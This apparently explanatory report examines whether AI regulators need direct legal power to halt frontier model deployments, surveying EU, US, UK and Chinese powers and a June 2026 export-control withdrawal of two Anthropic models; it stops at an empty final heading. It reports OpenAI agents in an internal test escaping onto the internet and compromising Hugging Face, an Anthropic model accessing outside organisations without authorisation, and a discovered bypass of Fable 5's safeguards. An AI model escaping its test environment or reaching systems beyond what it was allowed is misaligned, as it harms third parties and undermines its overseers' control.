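# Whether AI regulators need direct authority over developers to pause or halt deployments

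## What halting an AI deployment involves

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. A model can turn out to be dangerous after people have started using it. For example, it may help people break into computer networks or act against the instructions of those in charge of it. The developer may then stop the model on its own initiative. If it doesn't, a government can order or ask it to, or turn to the companies whose machines run the model.

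A halt is any suspension of a model's availability or operation, whether temporary (a pause) or permanent (a withdrawal). The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Testing before release does not remove the need for halts. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for how developers should respond to problems discovered after release, gives two reasons: testers miss things, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a released model, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

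### From a user's request to the data centre

Suppose a bookkeeper asks the assistant in her accounting program to find overdue invoices and write to the customers who owe money. The program comes from a deployer, a company that offers or uses a model in a product or service. Often the deployer is also the developer, as when someone uses ChatGPT on OpenAI's website. The bookkeeper can stop using the assistant at any time by closing the window, which affects nobody else.

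Her program adds its own instructions and sends everything over the internet to the developer's service, with a digital key that identifies the deployer's account. The deployer could stop the process here by removing the assistant from its product, but other deployers' customers would still have their assistants.

The developer's service checks the API key, counts the request against the account's limit, screens the text for forbidden content and passes it to a particular version of the model. This gives the developer finer control than anyone else in the chain. It can turn away one customer or all of them, switch off one function, or substitute a different model without the user having to do anything. The main complication is a business partner that holds its own copy of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to handle such arrangements carefully and to reserve the right in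 their contracts to restrict or withdraw a model.

The model itself runs on specialised chips in a data centre, and running it to produce answers is called inference. The machines often belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers for training and running models. The provider can cut the developer off, but it has less precise control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) judged it "highly feasible" for a provider to revoke a customer's access, which providers already do routinely. In the paper's assessment, a provider could not single out one model among everything a customer runs without looking at the customer's code or data. Some developers also run their own data centres, which leaves no separate cloud provider to cut them off.

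The answer goes back to the accounting program, but the bookkeeper also asked for letters to be sent. A system that carries out tasks like this with little human involvement is an agent. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, Perez (2026) distinguishes between the model, which only produces a request to send an email, and the conventional program that holds the email account's password and sends it. Whoever controls that account can therefore stop the letters by revoking the password, whatever the model produces. However, control over an agent is spread among the model, its tools, the cloud services, the deployer and the user, and Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

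All of this applies to a hosted model, which users reach over the internet while its weights stay on computers the developer controls or rents. An open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to copy and run, has no such chain, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Public service, internal use and training

A developer may keep using a model in-house after withdrawing it from customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment differs from development because the system is already being used for real work.

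Internal use can be riskier than public use in some respects. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may grant an internal system powers that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or starting to train other models. Outsiders also see much less of internal use. Public products generate user complaints, press reports and tests by independent researchers, but outsiders get no such evidence about internal use unless the company chooses to disclose it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, expects the problem to grow because it predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies building them.

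In July 2026, according to Perez, some 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in an internal test of their hacking abilities found a way onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An order to take OpenAI's public products offline would not have affected those agents, because they weren't part of any public product.

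Training is a third activity. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) divide it into training proper, which creates the weights, and post-training, which adjusts them to change what the model can or will do. They treat restrictions on training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government might need, and observe that once a dangerous model exists, restrictions on training are no longer relevant and the focus has to shift to inference.

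How far a halt should reach depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals are using a model to write malware, closing the public service may well be enough. If the worry is the model's own conduct, the copies inside the company matter at least as much, since they may have weaker safeguards and wider access. An order only to stop offering the model would leave those copies running.

### The range of measures

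A developer that discovers a problem has many options short of halting a deployment. O'Brien and colleagues catalogue them in detail, and the main ones are listed below from mild to severe.

| Measure | What the developer does | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | Refuses requests from particular users or customers | Only those users |
| Slowing the service | Caps the number of requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | Mostly heavy users |
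| Disabling one capability | Filters out certain answers, or removes a function such as web browsing | People who relied on that function |
| Returning to an earlier model | Sends all requests to an older version | Everyone, though the service continues |
| Suspending the model | Stops answering requests, and keeps the weights so that service can resume | Everyone |
| Withdrawing the model | Takes it off the market for good, and in the extreme case destroys the weights | Everyone, permanently |

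The first three leave the model running. Returning to an earlier version halts the newer model, but the bookkeeper still gets an answer, so this option is attractive when many businesses depend on the service. It only helps if the earlier version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues allow for cases where the developer can't tell whether earlier versions share the fault and has to pull them too.

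Two hypothetical scenarios show why it is hard to decide in advance how far to restrict access to a model. In the first, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour, which unexpectedly makes the model capable of powering autonomous agents. Someone uses these agents to destabilise a small country's government. Restoring the old limit is enough, even with exemptions for customers approved beforehand, such as emergency services, and the company traces the culprits over the following months. In the second scenario, a rival company's model leaks onto the internet, and people use it to devise attacks that get past the safety filters of a more capable model. The more capable model then gives out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. Its developer considers keeping approved customers connected, but realises that the attackers could break into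 those customers' accounts and shuts everyone out.

The severe measures also become more disruptive as a model spreads. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been around long enough for much to depend on it. Shutting down a model that other companies have built into their products can break those products, and O'Brien and colleagues think this could cause deaths in some industries. An official whose only legal power is to demand a complete shutdown may hesitate to use it, or may use it when limiting one function would have been enough.

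### Four bases for a halt

Being able to stop a model is different from having the right to require that it stop. Perez asks four questions of any arrangement for stopping a machine: what can technically be interrupted, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. He also tried to measure what is missing in practice by having two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The figures are best treated as rough, because reported incidents are not a random sample and language models made the classifications.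 They suggest that a new legal power would help more with some kinds of harm than with others.

When a model does stop at a government's instigation, the halt can rest on any of four bases.

**Direct authority** is a public body's legal power to issue an order that binds the developer itself, enforceable by a penalty or a court. For example, a safety agency might learn that a model is giving users working instructions for disabling hospital equipment. If a statute names this kind of danger as a trigger, an event or finding required before the agency may order a halt, the agency could order the developer to suspend the model by midnight and fine it for each day of delay. The developer could appeal but would have to comply in the meantime. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in July 2026, would create a power of this general kind, though Anadolu Agency's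 *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would still carry out the order and the government would not get a switch of its own.

**Cooperation** is a halt that the company agrees to without a legal duty to do so. In the hospital example, an official telephones the developer and describes the evidence, and the developer suspends the model that evening. The developer could instead have called the evidence weak and left the model running. Real cooperation is often less cordial. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the US government's request, although no running model had to stop. Perez, who traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements, describes the company as complying under protest. Jawboning is more coercive, because officials back their informal pressure with the threat of some other power. A company that gives in to it has formally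 consented, but how voluntary that consent is depends on the threat.

**An intermediary order** is a legal order to a third party, such as a cloud provider, to stop serving the developer. Suppose the developer in the example doesn't answer the telephone. A court orders the company that owns the data centre to close the developer's account, and the model goes offline within the hour. The developer's other models in that data centre also go offline, including one that a school district uses for timetables, because the provider can't tell them apart from outside. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to take on such a role as a complement to rules for developers.

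**Borrowed leverage** is the power to halt a deployment under a law made for another purpose. For example, if no statute mentions dangerous AI models, a consumer-protection office might find that a developer has misdescribed its subscription terms and have sales of the service suspended until the company corrects them. This takes the model offline, as officials wanted. But when the company publishes accurate terms a week later, the suspension lapses, and the model's instructions for disabling hospital equipment are available again. Such an order can bind a developer as firmly as direct authority would, but its legal ground has little to do with the danger, so it may end too early or reach too far. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which let it forbid the transfer of technology to foreign countries or persons, to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. As Perez recounts,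 Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### The question of consent

The question is whether the state's ability to stop a model should depend on the developer's consent. Under cooperation, it does. Intermediary orders and borrowed leverage can work without that consent, but only where a suitable third party or law exists. Supporters of direct authority want regulators to be able to halt a deployment when a developer refuses, even if they expect refusals to be uncommon and the power to be seldom used. Those who prefer cooperation may distrust some companies but still think that a standing power to shut down a widely used service would do more harm, through misuse or error, than the rare refusal would.

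Whether humanity should pause AI development is a separate question, though it is discussed in similar terms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a global moratorium on frontier AI from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make a moratorium possible on demand, and argues that even people who see no need for a moratorium should want the Off Switch. Having the power to suspend a single model is likewise separate from using it. Barnett and colleagues find that every plan they examined for a global halt requires substantial control over computing hardware, through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting chip manufacture, and that most of the plans rely on technology that is not ready. Suspending one hosted model requires neither these hardware controls nor new technology.

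A person can consistently support a moratorium on future AI systems without supporting the withdrawal of existing ones, or the reverse. In *What's in a Pause?*, Davidmanheim (2023) argued for an international moratorium on dangerous future systems and took it as widely agreed that models already in use would stay on the market.

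## Which powers governments already have

Whether a regulator needs a new power to order a halt depends partly on what it can already do. The relevant questions about each existing power are whom it binds, what triggers it, how fast it works, what the penalty is for disobeying it, and whether the legislature created it for this purpose. The European Union has come closest to having a power designed for frontier models. American and British officials would mostly have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

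### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI models separately from AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Act's enforcement as a hybrid of central and national oversight. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office also supervises any system that a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT is such a system, so the AI Office supervises both ChatGPT and the model it runs on.

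The Act calls a model's developer its "provider". The strictest duties, such as evaluating the model and assessing its dangers, apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission designates it.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers over providers as a series of escalating steps. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request documents and other information it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers, and the provider must supply the information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model, with independent experts if it wishes. Under *Commission Implementing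 Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a procedural regulation of July 2026, that access can extend to the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would let the company track the tests.

The Commission's power to halt a deployment comes from Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It "may request", "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so as worded it would let the Commission request a withdrawal without evaluating the model first. A provider would probably reply that withdrawal can't be "necessary and appropriate" before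 anyone has examined the model.

The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the law.

### Whether an Article 93 request is an order

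The word "request" in Article 93 suggests that a provider may decline. The neighbouring articles lend some support to that reading, since under Articles 91 and 92 the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and Article 93 has no equivalent sentence. The Act's provisions for national authorities use "require" instead.

Article 93 gives the Commission direct authority over developers, even though it is worded as a power to request measures, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Springlex's copy of the Act, one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, also describes providers' obligations as "enforceable" through such requests, including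 requests to withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission has limited means of enforcing that authority, however. Nothing in Article 93 lets it take a model offline itself if the provider refuses. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million, and might prefer to pay if withdrawal would cost it more. Article 101 does mention a "periodic penalty payment", the kind of recurring charge that makes continued refusal expensive, but only in explaining how to set the amount. The sentence that grants the power speaks of fines. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for every violation it lists.)

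Fining a company also takes time. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and, under the procedural regulation, give it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, according to *Recital 169* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

The same regulation gives the Commission a quicker power for emergencies, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may "order interim measures", including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must show an infringement at first sight (a prima facie finding).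 The regulation sets no minimum notice period for such an order.

A developer could challenge the legal basis of interim measures by arguing that the Commission gave itself a power that the EU's legislators had withheld. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. Neither provision mentions interim measures, and Article 93 refers only to requests. The Commission would presumably answer that a power to punish infringements is of little use if it can't prevent serious harm in the meantime. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as punishable conduct, so the Commission might have to base any fine on the underlying infringement.

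### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and companies' training data.

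On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases were the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

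The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. She explained that information requests always come first and that investigations can follow. The Commission did not ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in any of these reported steps.

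The incidents happened during testing, so it is also unclear whether the Act covers them. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's view that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Even if the official is right, withdrawing a model from the market would not stop its developer from using it internally.

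The Commission may also need time to build a case. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened formal proceedings against large platforms within months of the law applying to them, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

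### What national authorities in Europe can do

National authorities have a firmer power over AI systems under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, described here from the European Commission's text before the July 2026 amendments. An authority that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't act adequately, the authority must take provisional measures to prohibit or restrict the system on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans outright.

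This procedure covers only high-risk systems that present a risk, banned practices, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. *Article 82* lets authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. However, amendments to the Act have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated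 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

Italy halted a chatbot before any of these provisions existed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a national authority can limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can hardly operate without processing such data, so a ban can amount to a halt. A company that disobeys a ban can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

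On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. A data leak ten days earlier had added to its concerns. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. The authority then published a list of conditions, and the service returned on 28 April after OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

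DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reacted differently when the same authority asked in January 2025 what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could reportedly still use the website. DeepSeek's main model was also open-weight, so the order could not stop other people from running their own copies.

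The ChatGPT order shows that an authority can halt a hosted model within days if the developer wants to keep doing business in the country. But the order relied on privacy law, so OpenAI could end the halt with privacy measures alone.

### United States federal law

The United States has no federal law written specifically to halt a dangerous AI model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would create one. For now, federal officials have five main options.

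Export controls are the fastest of these powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to obtain a licence before it transfers sensitive technology abroad or to foreigners inside the United States. The department can use this power when it has a national security or foreign policy concern, and it can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without first making a public rule. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The controls don't cover Americans at home, although the June 2026 order ended up cutting off their access too.

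How far export controls apply to hosted models is debatable, because the Commerce Department has in the past treated remote use of software on a cloud provider's computers as a service rather than an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it.

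The Defense Production Act of 1950 is less suitable for halting AI deployments than its reputation suggests. It lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts that national defence requires, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The president could perhaps use the allocation power to direct computing capacity away from a developer, but that would be a very broad reading of a statute designed to secure supply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Act to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The maximum penalty for wilfully violating the priority and allocation rules is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would hardly deter a large company, although the prison term might deter its executives.

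Emergency economic powers can work within hours of a presidential declaration. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, with criminal penalties as severe as those for export violations. The emergency must stem from an unusual threat that originates wholly or largely abroad, so the statute applies much more readily to a Chinese developer than to an American one whose model causes harm at home. It also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". Federal courts relied on these exemptions in 2020 to block orders against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A developer could raise the same defence for a model that produces text.

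The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A dangerous model could meet this test, although a test based on injury to consumers is a poor fit for harms such as an attack on a power grid. To stop a practice, the FTC must hold an administrative hearing, reach a settlement or ask a federal court for an injunction, so it can't order a company to stop on the day it finds a problem. A company that violates a final FTC order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. The nearest precedent for halting an AI deployment is the FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years after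 its system had falsely identified customers as shoplifters.

A court injunction can stop almost any conduct if someone has a legal claim. The claimant must usually show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that an injunction is fair and in the public interest. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for no more than 14 days. If a company disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt of court and impose fines that grow daily. The main difficulty is finding a legal claim. For example, if an AI agent broke into a company's computers, the company could sue under the federal anti-hacking statute, but that statute generally requires intentional access, and the developer may not have known what its agent was doing.

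### State laws on frontier models

Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no agency the power to order a halt, but a company that promised in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions would break the law by failing to do so. However, the company writes the framework and can amend it.

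New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also forbade developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version negotiated with the governor dropped that prohibition and followed California's approach. The Act does not empower any agency to order a model offline. Illinois SB 315 adds independent audits, which can give officials evidence of a danger much earlier, but officials still need a separate power to act on it.

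### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no statute for halting frontier models. As in Italy, the data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, an urgent notice can take effect after 24 hours, and a company that disobeys can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court for a form of intermediary order, which makes internet providers or app stores restrict access to an online service that breaks the Act. Whether the Act covers a given chatbot depends on how the chatbot works.

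The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse within 30 days unless ministers make new ones. They could bind a developer directly, but offences under them carry at most three months in prison or a fine.

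China has an explicit power to suspend AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use that don't involve a public service. The rules deal largely with content, data and users' rights. Where other laws set no penalty for a violation, authorities can warn the provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which works like an order to an intermediary.

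### The powers compared

| Power | Whom it binds | Trigger | Speed | Cost of disobedience | Made for dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: request under Article 93 | Developers of general-purpose models | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed period; a fine takes much longer | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes |
| EU: interim measures | Developers of general-purpose models | Urgent risk and apparent infringement | Potentially days | Unclear; a fine for the infringement itself | Yes, but open to legal challenge |
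| EU: national order under Article 79 | Companies responsible for AI systems | A risk and a breach of the Act | At most 15 working days after the finding | The authority restricts the system itself | Yes, for systems |
| EU: privacy order (Italy) | Any company processing personal data | Breach of privacy law | Immediate | Up to 4% of turnover or €20 million | No |
| US: export controls | Companies transferring controlled technology | National security or foreign policy | Days | Up to 20 years in prison | No |
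| US: Defense Production Act | Companies supplying goods or services | Needs of national defence | Days to weeks | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | No |
| US: emergency economic powers | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Declared emergency with a foreign source | Hours to days | Up to 20 years in prison | No |
| US: FTC | Most businesses | Unfair or deceptive practice | Weeks to years | Over $50,000 per violation of a final order | No |
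| US: court injunction | The defendant and those acting with it | A legal claim and irreparable harm | Hours to months | Contempt of court | No |
| California and New York frontier laws | Large frontier developers | No power to order a halt | Not applicable | Penalties for breaking disclosure and safety-framework duties | Yes, but for transparency |
| UK: privacy notice | Any company processing personal data | Breach of privacy law | 24 hours if urgent | Up to 4% of turnover or £17.5 million | No |
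| UK: emergency regulations | Anyone the regulations name | Threat of serious damage | Days | Up to three months in prison or a fine | No |
| China: suspension order | Providers of public generative AI services | Refusal to correct a breach, or a serious case | No fixed period | Penalties under other laws | Partly; mainly for content and data |

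## How the United States took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw its two newest models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The case is a useful test of existing powers because officials first asked Anthropic to stop and then ordered it to.

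### The spring dispute over Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers found them.

Later that month Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Administration officials told the company they opposed the plan on security grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson,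 2026) reports the same opposition from an administration official. Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing additional recipients with the government. As far as is publicly known, officials issued no legal order.

At first Anthropic seems to have deferred to officials. It submitted a list of 111 organisations, and they approved it. But The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* reports that Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. Officials said it took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off the firm's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the firm's name. Officials at the Defense Department,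 the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to impose export controls, but others in the administration thought this too drastic.

The government thus gained a say over who could use Mythos, without invoking any law. But it depended on Anthropic to tell it who the users were, and the two already had little trust in each other. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic was challenging that label in court.

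### A voluntary framework and a new model

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the framework, developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes the obvious gap that a major developer could decline to take part.

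The order also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing such models. The order left agencies' existing powers intact, so this statement did not legally prevent the Commerce Department from acting under export law ten days later. But a developer reading the order would hardly have expected a licence requirement.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, while the agencies were still designing the framework. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

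Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning.

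### Friday 12 June

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic left them running. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the weakness was narrow.

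A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, a company-specific order known as an "is informed" letter, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

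The requirement allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it covered foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user in the country and of its own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

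Later accounts often link the 90-minute deadline to the letter, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and the Atlantic Council's account. In Axios's chronology, the deadline came with the telephone call, about four hours before the letter, and had no known legal force. Anthropic let it pass. The letter was a legal order that took effect immediately, and Anthropic complied that evening, in a little over four and a half hours.

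### The talks and the return

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington on Sunday 14 June. That day, more than 120 security and technology professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can currently build.

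The talks later resumed and became daily. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* puts the number of these organisations at roughly 100, all in the United States.

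Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. According to 9to5Mac, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for future releases and to report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US institutions while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. Without the licence requirement, that limit now appears to depend on the company's agreement.

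Sources put the outage at 18 or 19 days. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 a day later.

### Who refused to cooperate

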